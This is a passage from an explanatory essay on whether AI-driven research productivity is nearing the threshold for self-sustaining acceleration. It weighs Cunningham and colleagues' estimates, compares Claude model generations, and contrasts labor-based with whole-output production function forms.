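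The remaining number is how much research effort rises with capabilities. The paper has almost no direct evidence for this number and instead solves for the value needed to meet the condition. Since 1 × 6.5 × 0.15 is about 1, each additional ECI point has to raise research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

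To estimate the actual value, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points less. At that time, studies had not shown that AI clearly made engineers more productive. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speedup from using Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, and they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. To reach the threshold, research would have had to become nearly twelve times as productive over the same interval.

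They conclude that self-sustaining acceleration is not happening yet, but that the response is probably rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In their METR note, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. It depends on the return to research, which relies on an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold a year for all stages of training. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, below the 9% estimate. If efficiency triples each year but research effort has grown more than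 threefold a year, perhaps because companies now use much more compute to run AI researchers, the threshold is higher than 15%.

### Why the form still matters

The form of the production function already affects how the survey answer converts into research effort. If a fourfold speedup means that researchers' labor counts for four times as much, then with α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, research effort rises only 1.9-fold, or 4% a point instead of 9%.

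Cunningham and colleagues also assume the labor form in their proposed method for counting effective AI researchers, which multiplies the number of researchers by a power of capability, C^γ. With this method, the response of research effort is γ times the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. They cite work that implies a γ of about 0.15 to 0.3. At 0.3, that share would have to exceed half to reach the threshold, and at 0.15 even a share of 100% would fall just short. No company publishes the share, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the fraction of its research compute used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

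A forecaster projecting the 9% forward has to decide how it will change. Cunningham and colleagues warn that it could fall if experiment compute becomes a bottleneck, and that an acceleration at one moment may not last. How far it would fall depends on whether better AI researchers count as more labor or get more from each unit of experiment compute.

Suppose that better models and wider use raise the response to 20% a point, well above the threshold. In the whole-output form, each point raises researcher quality by 20%, and the response stays at 20% as long as taste keeps improving at that rate. In the labor form, with a labor share of one half, quality must rise by about 40% a point to produce the same response.

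After about six more points, effective labor has grown tenfold, the labor share has fallen to 38%, and the response is back down to 15%. At Epoch AI's estimate of 15 points a year, those six points take about five months. After 16 points, the response is about 9% again. Extra copies of AI researchers would make the response fall sooner, because they too reduce the labor share.

The two forms therefore agree about the present and about the rise that Cunningham and colleagues expect, and they differ only after the threshold. Readers also have to choose between the forms before they can treat Tadepalli's figure of 49% of draws, which leaves out experiment compute, as a forecast of lasting acceleration. A company that tracked the response with each new model would see it level off under the whole-output form and decline under the labor form. If the company's compute grew in the meantime, it would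 first have to separate out that effect, because more compute raises the labor share and can hide the decline.
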